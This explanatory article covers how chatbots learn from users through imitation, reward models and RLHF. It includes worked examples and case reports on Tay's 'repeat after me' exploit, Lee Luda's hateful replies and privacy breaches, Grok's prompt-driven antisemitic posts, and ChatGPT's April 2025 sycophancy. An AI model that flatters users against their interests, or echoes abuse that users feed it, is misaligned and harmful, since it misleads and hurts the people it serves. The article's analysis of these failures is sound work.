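# Learning values and behaviour from crowd-sourced user input in AI systems

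## How AI systems learn from the public

Public input is anything members of the public supply that changes how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves, such as messages, ratings, votes or moral judgements. Developers use it in three main ways. They train a system to imitate what people write, reward it for producing what people approve of, or train it on people's judgements about right and wrong. Most of these systems are language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and many reach the public as chatbots. The practice matters to value alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human values, because it appears to offer a way to obtain those values without writing them down, though how far this works is disputed.

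### Who supplies the input, and why developers want it

Organic users are people who use a deployed system for their own purposes. Crowdworkers are people whom a developer or researcher recruits through an online platform and pays per task to write or label data. Crowdworkers are convenient because they rate every answer they are shown and follow guidelines, and a researcher can check their work. Organic users have no obligation to the developer, and most of them ignore the rating buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people left a heart reaction on about 0.1% of the messages they received from Meta's chatbot.

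Some published experiments on learning from users have relied on paid crowdworkers instead of the public. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that learns from its users, but the users in the experiments were crowdworkers told to chat naturally. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) also relied on paid workers. It warns that organic users might stop using a system that kept asking them for detailed feedback, and that some might teach it misinformation or toxic behaviour.

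Developers accept these drawbacks largely because organic data matches real use. Crowdworkers may not raise the topics that users would, and a system that performs well in conversations with crowdworkers can do poorly with users. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) retrained Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot on its conversations with adults in the United States. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, they argue that there is hardly a substitute for deploying a system and seeing what people do with it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI programmer, similarly write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a training environment can simulate the computer much more easily than the person using it.

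Organic data is also plentiful and cheap. For *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) built a free fantasy role-playing game in which people talked with a model. Advertising was the only expense, and each utterance cost a fifth as much as one from crowdworkers. The game drew 13,188 players, while the earlier dataset for the same fantasy world came from 1,052 crowdworkers.

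The evidence is weaker for the further hope that public input will cover people whom a small team would miss. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sampled 500 requests from each of three datasets, converted each request into a vector representing its meaning, and computed the average distance between pairs. Real conversations with ChatGPT scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 and 0.848 for two widely used sets of annotated feedback. The difference from the second set is small, and the measure reflects the variety of the requests rather than of the people who make them. One Meta researcher, Jason Weston, also co-wrote at least four of the studies above, so the published case for organic data relies heavily on one company's work.

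### One message, three routes

Suppose a chatbot asks Ana, an ordinary user, about her weekend. She replies: "My brother asked about his novel. I said I loved it, though I gave up at chapter two. Lying was the right thing to do." How her reply affects the model depends on what the developer does with it.

If the developer trains the chatbot to imitate its users, Ana's words become a training target. A training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the conversation so far (here, the question about the weekend) and y is the reply a human gave. The training procedure computes the probability the model assigned to each token of y, given x and the tokens before it, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise that probability slightly. After enough similar examples, the chatbot is more likely to answer a question about its weekend with a story like Ana's. The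 calculation does not take into account whether she has a brother or whether she was right to lie.

Hancock and colleagues filtered the replies that their chatbot learned to imitate. A separate model estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and the user's reply became an example to copy only if the score was above 0.5. Below that, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said, and trained on predicting the answer. Shuster and colleagues trained a model to imitate real players over three rounds. They began with crowdworkers' dialogue, added 50,982 examples from the game, then another 180,010, and with each round the model got better at picking the human's actual reply out of 20 candidates. They assumed that a sufficiently engaged person gives replies good enough to copy. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) call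 the method behind Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay purely imitative. Some of the people who engaged with Tay did so in bad faith.

Training an AI system to copy its users makes sense only when both do the same job. People give an assistant instructions and, as Xu and colleagues point out, do not want instructions back. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains ChatGPT to imitate ideal responses that humans or existing models wrote, and then applies rewards.

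On the approval route, Ana's message is the prompt, and the model learns from her response to the chatbot's answer. Suppose the model drafts two answers. Answer A tells her that she was kind, and answer B suggests that her brother may need an honest reader before he approaches a publisher. If Ana picks A, training makes answers like A more likely after messages like hers. Users can also signal approval without choosing between two answers or deliberately rating one. Cursor's engineers use the suggestions that programmers accept and reject. Jin and colleagues use complaints. When a user's next message asks for a change, a model rewrites its earlier answer to make that change, and training uses both versions, with the rewrite marked as better.

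A developer who trains on moral judgements would keep only Ana's verdict, so the example becomes a case (telling your brother you loved a novel you did not finish) and a label ("right"). A model trained on many such pairs learns to judge cases that nobody has labelled, and Ana's label makes it very slightly more likely to approve of white lies. In practice, researchers usually ask for such judgements directly. The website Moral Machine asked visitors to judge dilemmas about self-driving cars, and one research group used the responses to infer how much weight people give to, for instance, saving the young over the old. Kim and colleagues also discuss a project that used a program to derive a general principle from the intuitions of professional ethicists. Such verdicts, weights and principles change what a system does only if a developer connects them to something that acts.

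### Reward models and RLHF

A developer can train a chatbot directly on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Direct Preference Optimization, a method from 2023, does this, and Jin and colleagues apply a version of it to their original and rewritten answers. In the standard approach, however, the chatbot writes many new answers during training. No person has rated these, so developers use a reward model to score them. A reward model learns from human ratings or comparisons to score responses, and its scores then guide the training of another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual construction, which replaces a language model's output layer with a layer that produces a single number, the reward r.

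The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links these scores to people's choices. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

where exp(z) means the constant e raised to the power z. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69.

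Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose 100 users compare the two answers to Ana and 80 of them choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For this pair, the best gap between the scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, which gives a probability of 0.80 that a user chooses A. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the data as well as scores of 101.39 and 100, because only the difference enters the formula. Comparisons can therefore rank two answers without showing whether both are bad. They also don't show whether the 80 people chose A for its warmth, its accuracy or its length. A real reward model fits all its comparisons together, so a preference for A also raises the scores of other answers that resemble it.

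When a user gives an answer a heart, there is no second answer to compare it with, so Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. Hearts are so rare that the researchers had to raise the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to produce responses that score highly on a reward model built from human judgements. The language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make the high-scoring ones more probable. Without some restraint, the training can find answers that score well only because the reward model is imperfect. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty:

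average reward − τ × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is typically the language model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets how heavily this movement is penalised.

The size of that penalty, τ, strongly affects how often the trained model gives each answer. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/τ). Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, equally likely at the start, with the reward gap of 1.39 from above. If τ is 1, the trained model gives answer A 80% of the time, which matches the four-to-one split among users. With the same user preferences, the figure rises to 94% if τ is 0.5, and answer B appears only about once in a million times if τ is 0.1.

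Commercial developers combine several rewards. OpenAI rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, among other things. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and compared versions that gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The developer therefore had to decide how much the public's approval should count, since the hearts themselves could not determine this.

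### Learning now, learning later, and not learning at all

When Ana tells a chatbot about her brother, its next reply may mention him because her message is part of the prompt. The model's weights have not changed, though she may conclude that it has learned from her. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Willison (2024) explains that such a model works as a function that takes in the whole conversation so far and returns a continuation, and that the file holding the model can stay the same for months. Memory features extend the influence of a user's messages across conversations. In the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory, software saved short notes about the user and added them to later prompts. The 2025 version draws on past conversations more broadly, and Willison likens it to a dossier. Neither prompts nor memory features by themselves change what the chatbot writes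 to other users.

In batch learning, the developer gathers conversations and ratings, filters them, trains a new version on them and releases it to everybody. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI adds that even a user who has opted out may hand over an entire conversation by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists chats that users have agreed to share and data from crowdworkers as training sources. Withdrawing that permission later affects only future training runs; Anthropic does not remove the data from models it has already trained.

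A single message has very little influence on what a model learns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. A single rating may have more influence, because there are far fewer ratings.

Jackson and colleagues release a new version of Cursor's model as often as every five hours, each time after collecting a batch of billions of tokens from user interactions. This pace is unusual. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, writing about another Cursor model, note that most other providers train on static datasets.

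Strict online learning would update the weights during the conversation, so a correction from Ana could change the next reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) studies bots that adapt to a conversation partner's feedback in roughly this way, though it trains them in batches to make learning from real people feasible.

The public confuses these processes. Willison heard from people who had spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT because they believed they were training it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, and some thought the memory feature was a form of continuous training. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) feared that what they confided might appear in other people's chats, and some doubted that opting out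 stopped the learning. A rough test for most cases is whether a stranger who opened a fresh chat would get a different answer because of what Ana wrote. If not, her message has influenced a conversation but has not changed the model.

### Behaviour and two senses of "values"

Suppose that after a year of such training, the chatbot reliably comforts people who confess to white lies. It is harder to establish whether it has acquired a value, in the sense that it treats kindness as good or right, than to observe this behaviour. A system that produces whatever tends to earn a high score could give the same replies, and might comfort someone who had told a cruel lie just as readily. Conversely, a model trained on moral judgements may label lying "wrong" on a test and still produce falsehoods in conversation.

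The word "values" is ambiguous. Kim and colleagues distinguish what people actually prize from what is ethically right. A survey can measure the former, for example by showing that 80 people in 100 prefer the comforting answer. But they hold that observation alone cannot settle whether Ana ought to have lied. They call thinking otherwise the naturalistic fallacy, though they acknowledge that philosophers disagree about how robust that charge is. The distinction applies even when a system is trained on moral judgements. When Ana writes that lying was the right thing to do, she is making a claim about ethics, but the dataset records only that she thinks so.

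## Case reports: Tay, Lee Luda, Grok and the 2025 ChatGPT update

Much of what people believe about chatbots and public input comes from case reports, which are accounts of single incidents that developers, journalists or regulators wrote after something went wrong. Four prominent ones concern Microsoft's Tay, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, xAI's Grok and an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Some of the four are much better examples than others of a machine picking up bad values from its users, which is how commentators tend to describe such incidents. That description may be largely wrong for Tay, the most famous of the four.

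### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot wrote as a 19-year-old American girl for an audience of 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. Microsoft described the project as research on "conversational understanding". *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (The Verge, 2016) reports that the company promised Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay also had text to draw on before any user spoke to it. On an information page quoted by The Washington Times (2016), Microsoft said it had mined public data and used material from a staff that included improvisational comedians.

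Within hours, Tay was posting tweets that praised Hitler, attacked feminism and supported genocide. The bot signed off just after midnight, about 16 hours after launch, having posted more than 96,000 tweets. Microsoft deleted many of the most offensive ones.

Microsoft gave two explanations. In a statement to reporters on 24 March, printed by Fortune (2016), it said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of its research division, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He said his team had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

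Under the first explanation, Tay's learning was at fault. Under the second, the vulnerability might have let users get abuse into Tay's training data, but it could equally have been a badly designed command that involved no learning. PCWorld noted that Lee did not explain how the attack worked, and Microsoft never published a technical account.

### Whether users taught Tay anything

Anyone who sent Tay the words "repeat after me" could make it post whatever text came next. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, argued on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), that this command produced the worst of the tweets. He was disputing the usual account, in which trolls (users who deliberately supply abusive messages or false labels) talked to Tay until it absorbed their views. Journalists had already noticed the command. The day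 after the launch, Walker (2016) called it a poorly conceived piece of programming and part of the problem in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*.

Thomas reconstructed a timeline from tweets and from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy provoking mainstream targets. They opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours they sent the bot abuse more or less at random, which produced some funny replies but, in Thomas's reading, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the command by accident. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that they worked.

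Thomas concluded that the command was a hand-written rule that bypassed whatever system produced Tay's ordinary conversation. Chat systems of that kind do not normally carry out orders, and Tay had other fixed rules, including one that deflected questions about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. He guessed that the developers had written the command for testing and forgotten to remove it. In a later post he argued that it came from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library, or from something similar, which would make the failure one of ordinary quality control.

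In the first version of his post, Thomas also claimed that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system and could be reused in later conversations. The usual story depends on this claim, but Thomas withdrew it after searching for examples and finding none. The claim still appears in a case study of Tay in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which PromptRiskDB reproduces. According to the case study, attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, and the bot then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users.

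Davi Ottenheimer, who first drew Thomas's attention to the command, makes the strongest claim about how many of Tay's offensive tweets were dictated. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he writes that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was almost always behind the objectionable ones. Trolls would photograph only Tay's half of the exchange, so people who saw the picture did not see the instruction. But Ottenheimer gives no counts, and he describes the sample he published as small and non-random. The Verge's reporters also searched the tweets and concluded that "many" of the nastiest were copies.

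Tay also posted offensive tweets that users had not asked it to repeat. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Washington Times reports that when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied, "It was made up." The Verge found an unprompted insult to the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner, and a tweet calling her a hero.

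Dictation can't explain these replies, but they don't show that the trolls had taught Tay anything, because the text could have come from the public data that Microsoft collected before the launch. Thomas saw the Gervais reply as typical of software that recombines phrases from a large body of text, and pointed out that the same sentence pattern could have produced something harmless about Jesus and Christianity. The Holocaust reply could have a similar explanation. "It was made up" is a natural answer to many questions like "Did X happen?", so a system that matches answers to questions by their form could produce it without any Holocaust denial in its data. Tay could equally have learned the reply from a troll that afternoon.

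Microsoft could probably settle the matter from its logs. The share of hostile answers to neutral questions from ordinary users should have risen during the day if Tay had learned from the trolls, but should have been roughly as high in the morning if the hostile answers came from the original data. Nobody outside the company has been able to make this comparison. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to the code or the test results and might be wrong. An anonymous commenter on his post, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, wrote that it was really a search engine, but this can't be verified.

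On the public evidence, dictation probably accounts for most of the worst tweets, and there is no good evidence that users' messages changed how Tay answered other people. This weakens Tay as an example of a machine that copied its users' values, which is how philosophers such as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker use it. Thomas did not deny that trolls can corrupt a bot that learns, and he passed on a story from a programmer whose own chatbot turned racist within a day or two of activation. The story is an anonymous anecdote from an internet forum, but the programmer had checked the logs and traced the change to one vitriolic user. Some months later, the bot still occasionally produced something racist.

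### A duty of care for software that learns

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) extend the lesson of Tay to all learning software, which they define as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. They argue that all such software has the sort of vulnerability Lee described, so developers who open it to the public should expect trouble.

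Their argument starts from how companies test ordinary software. Developers check the code against a specification and then release it, after which the code stays fixed. When an error appears, somebody understands the program well enough to trace the cause. Learning software keeps changing after release, partly in response to people the developer did not choose, so tests before release cover a program that will soon have changed. It also often relies on neural networks, in which even the developers may be unable to connect a behaviour to the part of the network that produced it.

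Miller and colleagues infer that developers of such software bear "an additional burden of care". Not knowing how the program will behave is no excuse, since developers know in advance that they don't know. They set out four requirements. Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, preferably with volunteers. Law and regulation should protect the public, with something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people. Developers should be open about what they do not know about their system. They should also test more, filter more and wait longer before release than they would with ordinary software.

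They also regard human monitoring during the first 24 hours as the minimum for professional conduct, and argue that it would have kept the public from seeing the offensive tweets. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, an average of 100 a minute. If a reviewer needed five seconds for each, nine reviewers working at the same time could have read every tweet before it went out, though the delay would have made Tay a little less lively.

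The claim that *all* learning software has this weakness is harder to defend. By definition, users can change such a program, but they may not be able to change it much or make it worse. A developer who trains in batches can filter the data, test the new version and release it as fixed code, which restores most of the conditions of ordinary testing. The argument is strongest against strict online learning, where a message changes the system before anyone has read it.

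Tay is also a doubtful example of the weakness. If Thomas is right, the main fault was a fixed rule, the kind of fault that conventional testing is meant to catch. Miller and colleagues could reply that Microsoft still released an experimental system to the public without adequate supervision, and that seems correct. But then the duty of care comes from releasing a poorly understood product to a large audience, whether or not the product learns. The case of Lee Luda supports this broader duty, since its developer denied that the bot was learning from its users at the time.

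### Lee Luda, 2020–21

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Lee Luda (Iruda in some transliterations) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old female university student and attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. Members of online forums caused controversy by exchanging advice on drawing the bot into sexual conversations. Soon afterwards, users caused further controversy by posting hostile remarks it had made about minorities. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021) describes replies that expressed disgust at lesbians and hatred of transgender people, and one that contained a racial slur. Buaeri reported in *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy* that when a user asked "What if someone is disabled?", the bot replied that they had no choice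 but to die. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service in January 2021.

The public input came from two older products, Science of Love and Text At. People gave these apps their message histories from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging service, and the apps analysed how much affection the messages showed. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated how Scatter Lab then used the messages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, a summary of the commission's decision, Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to train the algorithms behind Luda. It also built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties and programmed the chatbot to answer by selecting one of them.

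Luda imitated people in an unusually literal way. Its replies were sentences that real women had written to someone else, and the trained part of the system chose which sentence best suited the conversation.

Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, rejected the comparison with Tay. In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021), he said that Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations with users. The company planned to train it on hostile conversations later, with signals about which language was acceptable. Scatter Lab attributed the offensive remarks to the original data rather than to anything users had said since the launch.

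DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* reports that some users deliberately encouraged Luda to make discriminatory comments. Their questions influenced which sentences Luda selected, but the sentences were already in the database. People had written them in private conversations with partners or friends, with no thought of corrupting a chatbot, so screening out every troll would not have removed these messages.

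Some of the messages may have revealed what young Koreans privately think about minorities, but others may have been about something else. Scatter Lab, defending its handling of personal data in The Korea Times (2021), described the database as "independent, separate sentences", and without the surrounding conversation it may be impossible to tell what a sentence referred to. Somebody who wrote "I really hate them, they look disgusting" could have been writing about lesbians or about centipedes, and the remark about having no choice but to die could have been a joke about an exam. The selection system might have learned a real association between minorities and disgust from the 9.4 billion messages, or only that a strong opinion often follows a question about what someone thinks of something. The original contexts would help to distinguish the two, but Scatter Lab has not published them.

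The same feature of the data undermined Scatter Lab's main safeguard, which blocked certain keywords and expressions. Kim conceded that such a filter could not prevent every inappropriate conversation. The reply "I really hate them" contains no slur, and it attacks a group only when it follows a question about that group, so a filter would have to judge the question and the answer together.

In its apology, Scatter Lab said that the remarks did not reflect the company's own thinking. There is no reason to doubt this, but it means the company had a standard for acceptable speech that its billions of messages did not provide. The system was trained to choose natural replies, so it favoured decent ones only to the extent that they were also more common.

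The legal consequences concerned privacy and consent, not what the bot had said. On 28 April 2021 the commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company used. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks the total down into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. Scatter Lab had relied on a clause about "New Service Development" in the terms for logging in to its apps. The commission decided that users could not have foreseen from those words that their messages would go into a chatbot, so they had not given explicit consent.

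It also found that the company had not removed or encrypted names, telephone numbers and addresses before training. The company had posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. It had also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. Scatter Lab announced that it would discard the data and the algorithms once the investigation ended, and would build its next chatbot from scratch.

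Users also brought a class action, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the identities in the data and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research, which needs no consent. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the court awarded damages of between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won per person. Scatter Lab appealed in July 2025.

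The legal problem was tied to what made the data appealing. Scatter Lab wanted natural conversation, and people write most naturally when they believe nobody else is reading. If the company had clearly asked for permission to use these messages as a chatbot's replies, many users would presumably have refused, and others might have been more careful about what they submitted. The people they were messaging had a further grievance, since they may never have installed either app.

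### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has an account on Musk's social network X, where users can ask it to reply to a post. In early July 2025 Musk announced an update and promised it would significantly improve Grok's answers. On 8 July the account began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily suspended the account.

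xAI explained the failure late on Friday, 11 July, in a series of posts from Grok's account. Ha (2025), in *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'*, judged the posts to be an official statement by xAI rather than text generated by the bot. In the central passage, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI traced the failure to an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it described as independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, old code xAI had meant to retire made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI removed the code and restructured the system around it.

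The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction had got into Grok's system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. The instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering. Israel National News quotes some of the wording that xAI blamed, including an instruction to "reply to the post just like a human". Another line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to produce unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user.

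If xAI's account is right, this was in-prompt influence, not training. A user's post became part of Grok's prompt, and the instructions encouraged a reply in the same spirit, but the model's weights did not change. The repair is consistent with this account, since xAI removed some code, whereas to undo bad training a developer has to restore an earlier version of the model or retrain it. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

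The model itself may still have been part of the problem. xAI established, at most, that the change that day lay outside the model, not that any model would have reacted to the instructions in the same way. Another chatbot, told to talk like a human and not to worry about political correctness, might have become rude or opinionated without praising Hitler. A model's response to a vague instruction depends on its earlier training, and the update that Musk had promoted only days before may also have had an influence. Researchers could test this by giving the old instructions and the same posts to several models, including earlier versions of Grok. xAI had a commercial interest in the answer, since it unveiled a new model, Grok 4, the day after the incident.

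The Grok case is mainly useful to the study of learning from the public as a warning that the cause of a bot's behaviour is easy to misdiagnose. To somebody reading X that day, a bot that had learned extremism from its users would have looked much the same as one that was echoing the post above it.

### ChatGPT, April 2025

The ChatGPT incident did involve training on user approval. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them even when this was inaccurate or against their interests. In its post-mortem, published on 2 May, OpenAI also described the model validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

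OpenAI usually develops several changes to a model separately, tests each one, and then combines them. This update included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

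An invented example shows how a modest change in the weights can have a large effect. Take the two answers to Ana again, the flattering A and the candid B. Suppose the primary reward scores B higher by 0.6, and a reward based on users' ratings scores A higher by 1.39. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, B's overall advantage is

0.6 × (1 − w) − 1.39 × w

The advantage disappears when w is about 0.3. As before, A and B are the only possible answers and are equally likely at the start. With the penalty τ set at 0.1, the trained model gives the candid answer B about 88% of the time when w is 0.2, and the flattering answer A about 88% of the time when w is 0.4. Only w differs between the two cases, and each reward's scores for A and B stay the same. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

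OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare the results with those for the old one, and the users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had concerns about its tone and style but did not specifically flag sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

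The good A/B results make sense given what the tests measure. OpenAI lists the measures as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use, all of which record whether people like or use the product. When a developer has just trained a model partly to win thumbs-up ratings, a test that counts those ratings will tend to confirm that the training worked. It is unlikely to show that people like the answers for a bad reason. The expert testers were useful because they were asking a different question, even if they expressed the answer vaguely.

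After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The signals OpenAI consulted over those two days included user feedback, so users seem to have helped expose the fault as well as create it. The company does not specify what kind of feedback it used. A person may well give a flattering answer a thumbs-up on Friday and, without contradiction, complain about a flattering chatbot on Sunday.

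The update violated OpenAI's existing Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Training and testing did not enforce this part of the spec well enough. In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider a trial phase in which volunteers could comment on a model before its release.

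OpenAI did not promise to stop using the ratings. Its post-mortem calls the thumbs signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It also describes user feedback as critical to OpenAI's decisions, while accepting that the company is responsible for interpreting it correctly. OpenAI's data-use page of March 2026 still allows training on rated conversations, and neither document states how much weight the ratings now have.

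There is a reasonable case for keeping user ratings. Users know things that OpenAI's staff do not, such as whether a recipe worked or whether an explanation made sense to a beginner. The asymmetry that OpenAI mentions may also matter. If a thumbs-down is good evidence of a fault but a thumbs-up may reflect only pleasure, a developer could use negative ratings to find answers for people to examine, and give positive ratings little or no role as a reward. But users may also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth, so someone would still need to interpret the negative ratings.

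### Frequency and cause

One well-documented incident is enough to refute a general claim. Lee Luda, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that a chatbot will produce abuse only if trolls have supplied it. Such counterexamples help developers decide what to test for, but the case reports do not show how likely a failure is.

The total number of Tay's tweets is available, but not the number that were offensive. One hundred offensive tweets would be about 0.1% of its output and 10,000 would be about 10%, but the screenshots in newspapers would have looked the same in either case, because journalists and trolls both selected the worst examples. Lists that include Tay are selective in a similar way. They seldom include Shuster and colleagues' role-playing game or Cursor's programming model, which also learned from the public but did not become known for failing. To estimate how often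 a system produces offensive output, researchers need a large and complete set of conversations, such as those that Meta collected from its chatbot BlenderBot 3.

The causes are also hard to establish because, in all four cases, the developer held most of the evidence and had a reputation to protect. Peter Lee's "coordinated attack" and xAI's "independent of the underlying language model" may both be true, but each is the explanation its company would have preferred. OpenAI's account is more credible in this respect because the company admitted overriding staff misgivings, though it presented its view of the causes as an early assessment.

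The 2025 ChatGPT update combined changes to feedback (the thumbs-up reward), memory and data freshness, which made it hard for OpenAI to identify the cause of the trouble. OpenAI had tested each change individually and found that each looked beneficial. It also had the old model and the withdrawn model, which included all three changes, but it reports no results for versions with only two. The thumbs-up reward may have caused trouble when combined with either of the other changes, or only with both.

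## Hostile users: deployment data and filtering experiments

Meta put BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, described it as a research prototype, and later published conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The dataset is one of the few public records of what unpaid users send a chatbot. Xu and colleagues, who used it to train a successor, report more than 353,000 conversations, 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Most of their analysis covers the 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks.

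### What people sent to BlenderBot 3

About 70% of participants had what Xu and colleagues call standard conversations. The other 30% had adversarial ones, in which they tried to trip the bot up or sent it toxic messages. This division was automatic. BlenderBot 3 already ran with a safety classifier, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and a conversation counted as adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. That took two flagged messages in a conversation of average length (23 messages), but only one in a conversation with fewer than 20.

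The researchers call this split "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends on what one counts. Adversarial conversations make up 26% of the conversations in the subset and contain 29% of the human messages. The classifier also performed poorly on messages from the deployment, scoring 51 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines how many unsafe messages a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. A version retrained on deployment data scored 98. The comparison puts the original at a slight disadvantage, because it had already missed any unsafe reply that the bot sent. Still, the 30% is best treated as a rough estimate.

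In a second measurement, three crowdworkers judged each of about 13,000 messages, and the majority verdict counted. They rated 66% of the human messages good, compared with 83% of the bot's. In adversarial conversations, they rated only 45.5% of the human messages good.

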